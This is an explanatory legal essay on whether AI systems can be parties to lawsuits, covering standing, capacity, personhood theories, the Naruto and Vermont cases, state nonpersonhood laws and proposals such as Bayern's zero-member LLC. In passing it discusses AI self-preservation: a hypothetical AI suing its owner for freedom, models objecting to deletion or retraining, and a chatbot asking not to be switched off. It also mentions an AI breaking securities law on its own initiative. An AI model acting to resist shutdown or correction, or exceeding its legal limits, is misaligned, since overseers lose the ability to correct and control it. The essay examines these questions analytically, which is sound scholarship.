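# Should AI systems be able to sue and be sued in their own name?

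## What it takes to be a party to a lawsuit

The parties to a lawsuit are the plaintiff, who brings the claim, and the defendant, who answers it. A party has to be something the law recognises, in practice a human being or a body such as a company, a charity or a city. AI systems do not have that status today. Courts hear disputes about them, but the people and companies who build, own or use them bring the claims and pay any damages. Legal theorists have asked for decades whether an AI could or should be a party itself, mostly as a thought experiment. The question is less hypothetical now that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) trade, negotiate and make expensive mistakes.

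The question combines several legal tests, which an example can help separate. Suppose an investment firm gives an AI agent control of a trading account holding $2 million. A fraudster sends the agent forged financial statements for a small company, and the agent pays $200,000 for worthless bonds. A month later, the agent agrees to sell shares to a pension fund but misreads the delivery date and never delivers them. The fund loses $500,000 buying the shares elsewhere. Can the agent sue the fraudster, and can the fund sue the agent?

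1. **Is the agent a legal person with capacity?** A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties. Capacity to sue and be sued is the power to be a named party. The agent has neither. Banks already run AI traders, and as Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, points out, those systems make every trade in the bank's name.
2. **Has it suffered an injury of its own?** US federal courts require constitutional standing, under Article III of the Constitution: a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that a court can redress. The $200,000 belonged to the firm. The agent lost nothing, unless failing at its task counts as a loss.
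3. **Does any law give it a claim?** Someone who sues under a statute needs statutory standing, which means being among those whom that statute allows to sue. Laws against investment fraud protect buyers, and the buyer was the firm. For the pension fund the matching question is whether any law puts a duty on the agent, and again the contract bound the firm.
4. **Who speaks for it?** Somebody has to hire the lawyer and decide whether to settle. Here that is the firm, whose interests might not match the agent's, if the agent has any.
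5. **Who receives or pays the money?** The firm, both times. If the fund could sue only the agent, and the agent owned nothing, the fund would win and collect nothing. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

Real disputes follow this pattern, with the company as the defendant. The insurer Nippon sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised law without a licence when a woman who had already settled with Nippon used it to flood a court with filings. OpenAI replied, as RTÉ reported in May 2026, that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill.

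An entity can pass one of these tests and fail the next. An infant is a legal person, can suffer an injury and can have a good claim, but cannot run a case. In *Naruto v. Slater*, about photographs that a monkey took of itself, a federal appeals court accepted that the animal had constitutional standing but held that the Copyright Act gave it no claim. A trustee may sue in the trustee's own name for money that will go to someone else, and the Massachusetts Court System's *Civil Procedure Rule 17* allows this without the beneficiary joining the case. An empty shell company has the capacity to sue and be sued but has no money. The answer to whether an AI can sue therefore depends on which of the five tests is in doubt.

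The tests also differ for plaintiffs and defendants. Only a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury. A defendant needs capacity and a legal duty, and must have assets for the suit to be worthwhile. A legislature could therefore allow AI systems to be sued, but not to sue, without deciding whether they can be injured.

### Capacity, companies and ships

In US federal courts, Rule 17(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines who has the capacity to sue or be sued, mostly by referring to other laws. *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)* applies the law of an individual's domicile (roughly, their permanent home) when they act for themselves, and the law under which a corporation was organised. For all other parties, the law of the state where the court sits generally applies. One of the exceptions lets partnerships and similar associations enforce federal rights under their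 common name.

An AI agent has no domicile in the ordinary sense and no corporate charter, so it would presumably fall into the last group. A federal judge in Ohio would apply Ohio law, and a federal judge in Texas would apply Texas law. An AI agent could therefore have the capacity to sue and be sued in federal court in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

Lack of capacity can end a case before the court considers what happened. In 2013 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a medical school lacked the capacity to be sued, without ruling on the disability-discrimination claims that a plaintiff named Lundquist had brought against it. The court distinguished capacity from standing by describing capacity, in a treatise's words, as "a party's personal right to litigate".

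Companies can sue and be sued because legislatures found it useful. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) traces the practice from medieval guilds and church bodies to the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century. Such a body outlives its members, limits what they can lose, and lets a creditor name one defendant instead of a thousand shareholders. Theorists still disagree about whether a company is shorthand for a web of contracts between people, a creation of the state, or a real entity with its own interests.

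None of this automatically applies to AI, because a company's decisions trace back to people, who also put in its money. Chesterman adds that AI systems do not need personhood to do business, since the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws already validate deals that software makes on someone's behalf. He argues that most states could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now.

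Ships look like a better precedent, since claimants do sue ships, but these suits are a way to recover money from property when its owner is out of reach. In maritime law a court can hear a case *in rem*, against the vessel itself, and can even find it "guilty" without anyone having to believe that the ship did anything. For example, if a repair yard has an unpaid bill and the owner is abroad, court officers can seize the ship in port. Either the owner then comes forward and posts security, or the court sells the ship and pays the yard from the proceeds.

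A legislature could copy this for the trading agent by letting the pension fund proceed against the $2 million account. That would help the fund a good deal, but it would not make the agent a legal actor or let it sue the fraudster.

### Two theories of the legal person

A legal person is usually defined as anything that holds rights or duties. The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki calls this the orthodox view, and his *Legal Personhood* (2023) distinguishes several versions of it. One requires only a single right or duty. Another requires both rights and duties, which awkwardly leaves out infants. A third, common in continental Europe, treats personhood as a general capacity to hold rights, which an entity must have before it can hold any particular right. In the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's version, the person is the set of rights and duties itself, and the human being is a separate, biological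 concept.

The definition is too broad. Cruelty laws protect animals' interests, which is enough to give them rights under one leading theory. Slaves in the antebellum United States could appeal against criminal convictions. Yet lawyers class neither animals nor slaves as legal persons.

Kurki's alternative is the bundle theory, which treats personhood, like ownership, as a set of separate legal positions called incidents. An entity can have some without the rest. The passive incidents are the ones an infant has. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the ability to own property and to benefit from contracts and other special rights, and immunity from being owned. They also include the means of redress, which are standing in court, the status of a crime victim, and the capacity to suffer a legally recognised harm. The active incidents need an agent that can handle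 them. The first is competence to exercise the other incidents without a representative, for instance by signing a contract. The second is legal responsibility in criminal law, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and elsewhere.

Being a party to a lawsuit over a contract is passive, and an infant can do it, whereas choosing to bring the suit is active.

Suppose a statute allowed an AI agent to sue for fraud in its own name and did nothing else. On the loosest orthodox version, the agent becomes a legal person when the statute takes effect, provided that a power to sue counts as a right, which theorists dispute. On the continental version, the legislature must first make the agent a person, or has done so unintentionally by passing the statute. On the bundle theory, the agent gains one incident, standing, and may otherwise remain the firm's property. The statute would also not settle whether the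 agent or a human acting for it decides to sue.

For this purpose the bundle theory is more useful, because it lets a legislature grant one element of legal personhood without appearing to grant all of them. It is also more complicated. *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel's review of Kurki's earlier book, argues that a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* rights, and that this simpler definition classifies infants, slaves, animals and companies just as well. Fasel counts standing to enforce a right, in person or through a representative, as part of what makes it fundamental. On that view, a power to sue would probably not be enough for personhood without a weightier right to enforce, such as a right to property.

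Kurki (2019) applies the bundle theory to AI without taking a side on whether AI systems should be persons, and gets different answers in three settings.

If an AI matters morally for its own sake, people can owe duties to it, and it could be a passive legal person, much as an infant is. Some legal protection would not be enough to make it one. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots, and thinks it would leave them where animals are now, with rights but without personhood. They would likely become persons if nobody could own them and the law treated shutting one down as attempted homicide.

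An AI can be held responsible even if it feels nothing. If it weighs costs and benefits, it might conclude that insider trading is profitable, and a credible penalty changes that calculation. Fines work only if the AI can own property, but disabling it works either way, because a disabled system cannot pursue its goals.

In commerce, Kurki asks how separate the AI's money is from its owner's, and how free the AI is to act without the owner's approval. The trading agent scores zero on both, so the firm must honour the bargain with the pension fund. If the law treated the agent as the firm's representative instead, the firm might escape a contract the agent had no authority to make, and the fund would bear more of the risk. Companies run by AI with no human members are at the other extreme.

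Kurki also has an answer to the puzzle about injury. Suppose an AI does all the work of a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. The AI may have no personal stake in the manuscript, but as administrator it has an interest in doing its job without obstruction, and Kurki thinks that is enough for it to hold rights. Those rights go with the post, so the AI loses them when the foundation replaces it with a newer model. On this account, a commercial AI could have something to sue over without anyone deciding that it is conscious.

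### Solum's trustee and Solum's plaintiff

*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) first set out many of these issues. Lawrence Solum, then a law professor at Loyola in Los Angeles, called the question "only theoretical" because no program of the time could do anything that would make a court take it seriously. He also had a philosophical motive: the debate over whether machines could really think had stalled, and he wanted to see what difference the answer would make in court.

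His more modest thought experiment resembles the case of the trading agent. A trustee holds legal title to property and manages it for a beneficiary. At stage one, a program does the daily work and a human trustee makes the investment decisions. At stage two, the program invests better than humans do, so people who set up trusts instruct the trustee to follow it, and one human signs papers for thousands of trusts. At stage three, someone removes the human, either to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle, and the question is whether the program could be the trustee.

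One objection to an AI trustee is that it could not answer for its mistakes, such as a careless investment that leads a beneficiary to sue. Solum replies that the AI could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee pays, so the victim would be compensated even though the AI has no assets of its own. He concedes that insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and that nobody can jail a program. He argues that this hardly matters if punishment is meant to deter, because a system that cannot steal does not need deterring. He finds the issue less clear if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson, though companies raise the same difficulty.

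The insurance part of that reply holds up well, but the rest relies on a 1992 view of software as doing only what its programmers intended. Solum himself noted that a sufficiently clever system might break securities law on its own initiative, and Kurki later used that same case to argue for penalties.

The other objection is that an AI may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Solum borrows the example of a trust whose terms require investment in Imperial Russian bonds. A program might keep buying them after the revolution because the prices were low. A trustee also has to be fair between a beneficiary who needs income now and one who inherits later, and, if sued, has to know when to settle and when the lawyers are running up the bill. Solum points out that human trustees are often bad at this, and suggests workarounds for an AI. The trust could end automatically if someone sues, a human could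 take over for the duration of the case, the AI could rely on its lawyers' advice, or a court could appoint a guardian ad litem, a person who protects a party's interests in one lawsuit. Relying on lawyers is circular, as Solum mentions only in a footnote, because whether the AI can hire one at all depends on whether the law already treats it as a person.

The law he describes has no separate category of trustee for simple trusts, so at least some AI systems would have to be able to handle trusts in general. Even if the law created a limited category, he would bar any system that left a trust unable to respond to an unexpected lawsuit. But he rejects the idea that the human on standby is the "real" trustee. If the AI runs thousands of trusts and never calls on that human, it would be odd to say that the human had been in charge of them.

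In Solum's second thought experiment, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake. It argues that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone to own it, and a lawyer files a civil rights action against its owner. Competence is no longer enough, and Solum considers three kinds of objection.

The simplest objection is that only humans can have such rights. Companies have some, but he doesn't rely on that example, because a company's rights may just stand in for those of its shareholders. He answers that the concept of a person could change once people live alongside capable AI, and he compares a flat refusal to look beyond one's own kind to the reasoning of slave owners. He admits that this is an intuition and won't persuade someone who thinks morality covers only humans. He also responds to the worry that AI systems with rights might take over, saying that the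 danger seems remote and that, if it were real, the remedy would be not to build them. That reply is now of no use to a court or legislature dealing with systems that already exist.

Solum next considers arguments that an AI would lack something essential. He excludes souls, because courts in a society of many faiths should not decide cases on theology, and he thinks disagreement about the good life likewise rules out any test based on whether an AI has one. He treats consciousness, understanding, feelings and free will alike. Only brains have produced consciousness so far as anyone knows, so the presumption is that an AI lacks it. But people infer one another's minds from behaviour, and jurors who dealt every day with AI systems that seemed aware might come to accept the claim. Behaviour is still only evidence, not proof. If science explained how consciousness arises and showed that a particular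 system only produced the symptoms, that would probably defeat the system's claim.

The last objection is that makers own what they make. Solum answers that parents make children but do not own them, and that being an artefact should not matter if the thing is otherwise a person. Even if AI systems started out as property, owners could free them, and a slave can still have some rights to fair procedure.

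The two experiments require different evidence. An inner life is irrelevant to whether an AI can do a trustee's job, including suing and being sued over the trust, but it matters a great deal if the AI sues on its own behalf. Solum would then want both the right behaviour and a scientific account showing that the processes behind it resemble those of a human mind. He thought no answer was possible until daily life with AI made the question urgent. Some of the technology he imagined, such as legal research programs that discuss a case and suggest arguments the lawyer had missed, is now ordinary office software, but there is still no scientific account of consciousness of the kind he wanted.

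## Suing through a human: animal cases, guardians and state bans

Infants are often parties to lawsuits without knowing it, because an adult runs the case for them. In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed extending that arrangement to forests, rivers and oceans. The idea was so strange then that Stone felt he had to assure readers he was serious, as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts. Justice William O. Douglas endorsed the proposal in a Supreme Court dissent the same year.

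Stone's article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*, sets out four conditions for a thing to hold legal rights. A public body must be willing to review what people do to the thing, the thing must be able to start a case on its own behalf, the court must count the injury to *it*, and the remedy must benefit *it*. A polluted stream fails the last three if only a farmer downstream can sue, the court measures the farmer's losses, and the farmer keeps the money. Under Stone's scheme, a friend of the stream would ask a court to appoint a guardian, who would sue in the stream's name and hold the damages in a fund to clean it up. Some people objected that nobody can know what a stream wants, and Stone replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water because it went dry and yellow.

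By these criteria, the trading agent has no rights against the fraudster who sold it worthless bonds. The firm brings the case, the court considers the firm's loss, and the firm gets the $200,000.

### The whales and the monkey

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer sued over Navy sonar on behalf of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that nothing in Article III prevents a suit in an animal's name if a statute authorises one. It then dismissed the case because none of the four federal statutes involved did so. The court reasoned that if Congress and the President had wanted to take "the extraordinary step" of letting animals sue, they should have "said so plainly".

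Both points determined the outcome of *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit's monkey-photograph case. Naruto, a crested macaque on an Indonesian reserve, allegedly took several pictures of himself in 2011 with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book. In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and a scientist who had studied Naruto since his birth sued for copyright infringement as his next friends. A next friend brings a case for someone unable to do so, without becoming a party to it. The scientist later withdrew, leaving PETA as the only next friend.

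PETA was a poor candidate for next friend because the role requires a significant relationship with the party, and PETA claimed no closer tie to Naruto than to any other animal. The court also declined to allow next friends for animals at all without express authority from Congress. Congress has authorised them for prisoners challenging their detention, and Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers "a minor or an incompetent person", but neither provision mentions animals.

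The majority went on to decide whether Naruto himself had constitutional standing, because a child without a next friend still has an injury, and a court can protect the child in another way, such as by appointing a lawyer. Competent lawyers had already argued Naruto's side. The whale decision bound the majority to find that he had standing. The complaint alleged that he was the author and owner of the photographs and had lost money, and at that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged are true. The same judges wrote that the whale decision was wrong and urged their court to reconsider it.

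Naruto lost on statutory standing because the Copyright Act does not plainly say that animals can sue. The Act also gives certain rights to an author's children, widow or widower, and those terms imply a human author. PETA objected that the Act doesn't expressly authorise companies to sue either. The court replied in a footnote that the Supreme Court already treats companies as persons, and that humans, not animals, form and own companies.

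Judge N.R. Smith agreed that Naruto could not win, but thought the court had no power to decide the copyright question. In his view, a federal court has jurisdiction over a case brought on someone else's behalf only if there is a valid next friend. Otherwise an unsuitable volunteer could lose the case and leave the real party permanently bound by the result. He added that many injured people choose not to sue, and that this does not entitle strangers to sue for them. He also had "grave doubts" that even Congress could authorize next friends for animals, because he read Article III as allowing next friends only where they have historically been used. If he is right, a federal statute appointing humans to sue for AI systems could fail for the same reason.

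### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

The finding of constitutional standing looks helpful to an AI plaintiff, at least in the Ninth Circuit. According to Smith, the whale decision compared animals to "artificial persons" such as ships and companies, so its reasoning is not obviously limited to living things. But Naruto's financial injury depended on the court's assumption, for the sake of argument, that a monkey could own a copyright. A lawyer for the trading agent could allege that the agent owned the $2 million account, but the firm would produce the account papers to dispute this. The whales' physical injuries are a closer model for an AI that objects to deletion or retraining, if either can harm it.

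With an AI, a court would also have to work out who the plaintiff is, which was never in question with Naruto, a single animal. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each copy can play any number of characters. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which opposes AI personhood, argues that the "swarm-like nature" of frontier systems makes them a worse fit for personhood even if they are conscious. A court would at least need to know whether an injury to one copy is also an injury to the others, and whether a judgment binds them all.

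The plain-statement rule carries over to AI more easily. A court that won't read "author" to include a monkey has little reason to read it to include a program. Liebman notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that an AI is not an author under the Copyright Act. Taken literally, the footnote about companies favours AI, since humans form and own AI systems. But the court supported it with an 1809 decision based on the people who make up a company, and no people make up a trading agent. The analogy would work for a company that used the agent, but that company can already sue.

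Rule 17(c) is harder to satisfy. Smith read "person" in that rule to mean a human being, partly because the older rule behind it referred to "infants and other persons so incapable" and because Rule 17(b) deals separately with companies. A court would have to accept that an AI is a person before it could treat the AI as an incompetent person. "Incompetent" also poorly describes a system that can draft the complaint. Such a system would lack only the legal capacity to sue, which a legislature could grant directly.

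The objection about motives may be the most serious. After the oral argument went badly, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect macaque habitat. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. PETA then joined Slater in asking the court to dismiss the appeal and set aside the ruling against Naruto. The court refused and raised the possibility that Naruto might have a claim against PETA. It quoted Chief Justice William Rehnquist's warning that next friends risk turning the party they act for into "a pawn to be manipulated on a chessboard larger than his own case".

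Those likely to sue as an AI's next friend have more at stake than PETA did, and they could use a suit in the AI's name to pursue their own aims. A developer might sue on behalf of its own model to block a regulator's order withdrawing the model from sale. A user might sue to keep a favourite chatbot running, and a campaign group might sue to set a precedent.

Smith worried that an animal can never credibly say what it wants. An AI can say what it wants at length, but not credibly, because its developer trained it how to talk and whoever is typing can push it towards a particular answer. Stone could tell whether his lawn needed water by touching the soil, but there is no equivalent check on a chatbot that asks not to be switched off.

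A guardian ad litem would solve part of this. The judge hearing the case would choose the guardian, so a volunteer with an agenda could not take the role uninvited. Solum suggested such a guardian for his AI trustee, which makes sense because the trust document defines the trustee's purpose and the guardian can decide whether a settlement serves it. The same would be true of the trading agent if it held money for others.

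The guardian of an AI suing on its own behalf would have no such document. Smith pointed out that guardians of infants can rely on what humans generally want. An infant who inherits a house, for example, would presumably like to keep it. Nobody knows whether a model would "like" to keep running, or whether replacing it with an improved version is a death or an upgrade. A guardian could ask many copies of the model the same question in different words. Consistent answers would show that training had produced a stable response, but they would not show that the model has something to lose.

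### The four entities in Vermont

A Vermont judge faced similar problems in March 2026. Seth Brunell, who is not a lawyer, asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. He said he had identified four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and was acting as their guardian. He said the changes would harm or destroy them, and he wanted the order issued before OpenAI could respond.

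Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court refused the motion in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026). He explained that Brunell had no legal relationship with the entities. Brunell had also assumed that they were autonomous and had free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its own software, and that they could choose him as their representative. Even without these problems, a person generally cannot sue to enforce someone else's rights, so Brunell lacked standing to bring their claims. His own complaint concerned lost income, which a court can remedy later by awarding money.

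The ruling is a weak precedent because a trial court made it on an emergency motion, without hearing from OpenAI. Richardson did not decide whether the entities existed, and he planned to hold a hearing once Brunell had formally served OpenAI with the papers. Still, his approach is closer to Smith's than to the *Naruto* majority's. He treated the lack of a relationship between Brunell and the entities as a reason to stop, and did not consider whether the entities had suffered an injury.

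No court had recognised a robot or an AI as a person when Liebman's article appeared in April 2026. The nearest thing to an exception was the Saudi government's announcement in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. It never released documents to support the claim, and Liebman thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

### Laws against AI persons

Some US states have passed nonpersonhood statutes without waiting for a better case than Brunell's. These statutes bar AI, and often animals and nature, from being treated as legal persons.

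Idaho enacted the first state ban in 2022. Its statute denies personhood to AI, natural features, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and it appears in the part of the state code headed "Parties to Actions". The first draft said "animals" instead of "nonhuman animals", which would have included human beings, and it had no exception for companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, offered a corrected version a week later.

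Utah's 2024 law is stricter than Idaho's. It forbids any governmental entity, including a court, to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories of things, from AI to weather. Unlike Idaho's law, it also defines legal personhood, as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person. That definition makes it harder to argue that an AI could have a company's status if nobody called it human. The law may still allow something in these categories to have a single right. One Utah senator who backed the bill thought that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to function without making it a person, which roughly matches Kurki's bundle theory.

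Tennessee followed in 2026 with a narrower law that only defines "person". According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The original bill also defined "life" and "human being", the latter to include the unborn from fertilisation, but LegiList's *SB 837* records a Senate amendment that removed both definitions. The House passed the bill by 93 votes to 2, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. A later Tennessee statute could presumably still let an AI sue if it used the term "AI system" instead of "person".

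These laws could also matter in federal court, because Rule 17(b) would probably require a federal judge to apply state law in deciding whether an AI has the capacity to sue or be sued. Idaho's ban could therefore keep an AI from being a party in federal court in Idaho unless Congress provided otherwise.

North Dakota does not ban AI personhood, though it is sometimes listed among the states that do. Its 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations. Liebman shows that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes.

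Ohio's bill goes furthest in barring suits against AI systems. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or serving as company directors, and make "any attempt to hold an AI system liable" void. Under the bill, the pension fund from the earlier example could not sue the trading agent in Ohio. The fund would lose little, because the bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm and treats everything the AI manages as belonging to the people or companies behind it. The bill would also let courts hold a subsidiary's owners liable if the subsidiary had been deliberately underfunded to avoid paying damages.

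The bill had its first committee hearing in October 2025 and was still in committee the following spring, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. It will probably never leave committee. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

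The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* is similar but voids only attempts to shift blame *solely* onto an AI. That wording might let someone name the AI as one defendant among several, although under the bill an AI cannot bear liability. The bill was pending in spring 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March, and LegiList's *HB 3546* last records it in the queue for a floor vote on 21 April. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a proposal in September. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that it would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

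### What the sponsors wanted, and what critics say

AI was one item on a list, and much of the support had little to do with it. Nichols said the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared personhood for livestock. When colleagues asked for examples of harm, she described an orangutan in Florida and a planned robot brothel in Texas. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, worried that environmentalists would use personhood as a weapon.

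Later sponsors did have AI in mind. Some of their reasons are religious. Tennessee House Republicans reported that Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". The more practical reason is accountability. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that the bill would stop people using AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability". Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to rule out a defence that News From The States summarised as "it wasn't me, the AI did it".

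That worry is reasonable, but a bare ban on personhood addresses it only indirectly, because someone can blame a machine whether or not it is a person. Unlike the Idaho and Utah statutes, which only deny personhood, the Ohio and Missouri bills address the problem by specifying who pays.

Liebman argues that these laws treat personhood incoherently. Brooks told a committee that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although Utah, like every other state, recognises companies as persons. Liebman also accuses the sponsors of stirring up a moral panic with apocryphal stories and of misrepresenting what animal and environmental campaigners want. He concludes that courts should stop telling those campaigners to take their case to the legislature, since legislatures have handled the issue so badly.

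He is convincing about the debates and less so about the statutes. On the orthodox view, a legal person is whatever the law says it is, so a legislature can include companies and leave out chatbots without contradicting itself. Most of his material also concerns animals and rivers, and showing that an argument against rights for the Great Salt Lake is unfair does little to settle whether an AI should be able to sue. Judges in Utah can no longer follow his advice, because the ban binds them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged that law under the state constitution in January 2025, and a trial judge dismissed the case in May, ruling that the court could not decide it.

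Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, an organisation, makes a narrower complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, which is that none of the laws has an expiry date or a way to take account of new science. He accepts that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, and he understands why legislators don't want companies to blame their software. He proposes that a ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that they be required to review it if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed.

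Any later legislature can repeal these laws, so Rost overstates the problem when he says that they close the question permanently. But repeal takes effort, and an AI has no vote and few lobbyists. Sponsors would give up very little by adding an expiry date. The date matters most for provisions like Ohio's, which would declare as a matter of law that no AI system is conscious. The rule that owners pay for the harm their systems cause does not depend on that declaration and could stay in force without it.

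## Legal entities and limited status for AI

Neither Naruto nor the four entities in Vermont had a legal status that a representative could rely on. Another approach is to create that status first, without settling whether the AI has a mind. This has worked for companies, and most of the proposals borrow from the law on companies, partnerships or employees. They differ on whether the AI itself ever becomes a party to a lawsuit.

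### Software as an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone authorized to act for another person, the principal, the way a shop assistant sells shoes for the shop's owner. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts should treat contract-making programs as agents in this sense.

Chopra and White thought the usual rule, under which a program's contracts always bind its user, was too hard on users once programs were choosing whom to deal with and on what terms. Under agency law, whether a contract binds the principal depends on the agent's authority, which can be actual (what the principal told the agent to do) or apparent (what the principal led outsiders to believe). Suppose an investment firm caps its trading agent at $100,000 a trade and tells every dealer so. A dealer who sells the agent $200,000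 of bonds could not hold the firm to the sale.

A program could make contracts for a firm without being a legal person. Chopra and White point to Roman slaves, who made contracts for their masters although the law did not count them as persons. If a dispute reaches court, the firm is still the named party, instructs the lawyer and pays.

A human agent who exceeds their authority can owe damages to the outsider they dealt with, because acting for someone implies a promise that one has permission. Nobody can sue a program for breaking that promise, so a dealer who had no way of knowing about the limit on its authority might have no one to sue. Legal personality would let the dealer sue the program, but this would help only if the program had money or insurance.

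Chopra and White distinguish two kinds of legal personality. The dependent kind works only through another person, as with a young child or a company. An AI with this status would be the named party, a human or a company would instruct the lawyer, and the AI's own assets or insurance would pay. Companies are not the only non-human precedent. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, considered a family's dispute over where a Hindu idol should be kept, and wanted a disinterested next friend to represent the idol.

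An AI with independent legal personality, the status of a competent adult, would instruct its own lawyer and pay out of its own property. Chopra and White would expect such a system to understand and obey the law, respond to penalties, make contracts and manage money. They thought this possible in principle, and thought the decision to grant the status depended more on practical convenience than on what the system is made of.

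The American Law Institute had already rejected even the modest version. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, because an agent has to be a person. Courts or legislatures could change that definition. The law professor Jack Balkin raised a more fundamental objection in 2015, arguing that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines help or harm someone. Agency law already divides losses between the firm and the dealer, and it can do so without the program appearing in court.

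### Partial legal capacity in Germany

German lawyers use the term *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* for legal capacity limited to listed purposes. For example, an unborn child can inherit if it is later born alive. Jan-Erik Schirmer's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Personality* (2020) proposed extending this partial capacity to AI systems, but only as far as their work as "sophisticated servants" requires. He hoped to fill gaps in liability without the side effects of full personhood.

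In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner argued that the rule treating a program's declarations as its user's own becomes a fiction once software makes real choices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had applied that rule in a 2012 case about a traveller who booked two airline seats online and entered "still unknown" as the second passenger's name. The booking system accepted the entry. The court held that the airline, not its computer, was making the declarations, and that the booking should be interpreted as a human would have understood it.

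He divided the problem by type of risk. When a single system makes its own decision, he would give it enough legal capacity to represent its user. The user would then be bound by its contracts and liable for its wrongful decisions, even if the user had not been careless. When a human and a machine work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, he would attribute the act to them jointly. When many systems interact and nobody can identify the one responsible, he would have an industry-financed fund pay the victims.

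Whether limited legal status would let an AI be a party to a lawsuit in Germany depends on section 50 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which says that whoever has legal capacity can be a party. Partial capacity seems to be enough. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that a civil-law partnership has legal capacity to the extent that it takes on its own rights and duties in business, and that it can sue and be sued to the same extent.

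Whether an AI can be a party to a lawsuit therefore depends on the purposes for which the legislature gives it legal capacity. If it can only represent its user, it has no assets or debts of its own, so the pension fund would still sue the firm, which would hire the lawyer and pay any damages. If the legislature also let the AI hold assets or owe damages, section 50 would probably make it a party for those purposes without further legislation, and damages would come from its own assets. German law treats the capacity to conduct a lawsuit separately and ties it to the ability to bind oneself by contract, so a statute would also have to grant the AI that ability or appoint a representative to run the case.

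Thomas Riehm opposed any legal personality for autonomous systems in *Nein zur ePerson!* (2020). Gerhard Wagner objects in *Robot, Inc.* (2019) that robots do not respond to the threat of damages as people do, so liability should fall on the manufacturers and users who can make them safer. A robot's assets or insurance would have to come from those people anyway, and a legislature can require them to insure without creating a new legal person.

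Wagner's argument is strong against proposals to make an AI pay its own debts. It is much weaker against Teubner's proposal, in which the user pays, and Teubner did not want software to have full personhood. The remaining dispute is whether "partial capacity" adds anything to a plain rule that users are liable for their software.

### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that in the United States no new status is needed. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later articles, he described how to put a program in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners are called members:

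1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which binds the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person puts money or other property into the company.
4. The person withdraws, and the company carries on with no members.

The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act is a model act that many states have adopted with changes. In its 2013 version, section 108 makes the company an entity distinct from its members, and section 109 gives it the capacity to sue and be sued in its own name. Section 601 lets a member withdraw at any time. But under section 701(a)(3), a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that most of the act consists of default rules. Section 105 lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not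 among them. On his reading, the founder can therefore override it in the operating agreement.

If that works, the company would be the named party, and a judgment could be collected only from its assets. The program would decide whether to sue and when to settle. The company would need a human lawyer, since companies can appear in US federal courts only through licensed counsel. But the lawyer's client would be the company, which avoids the circularity in Solum's trustee example.

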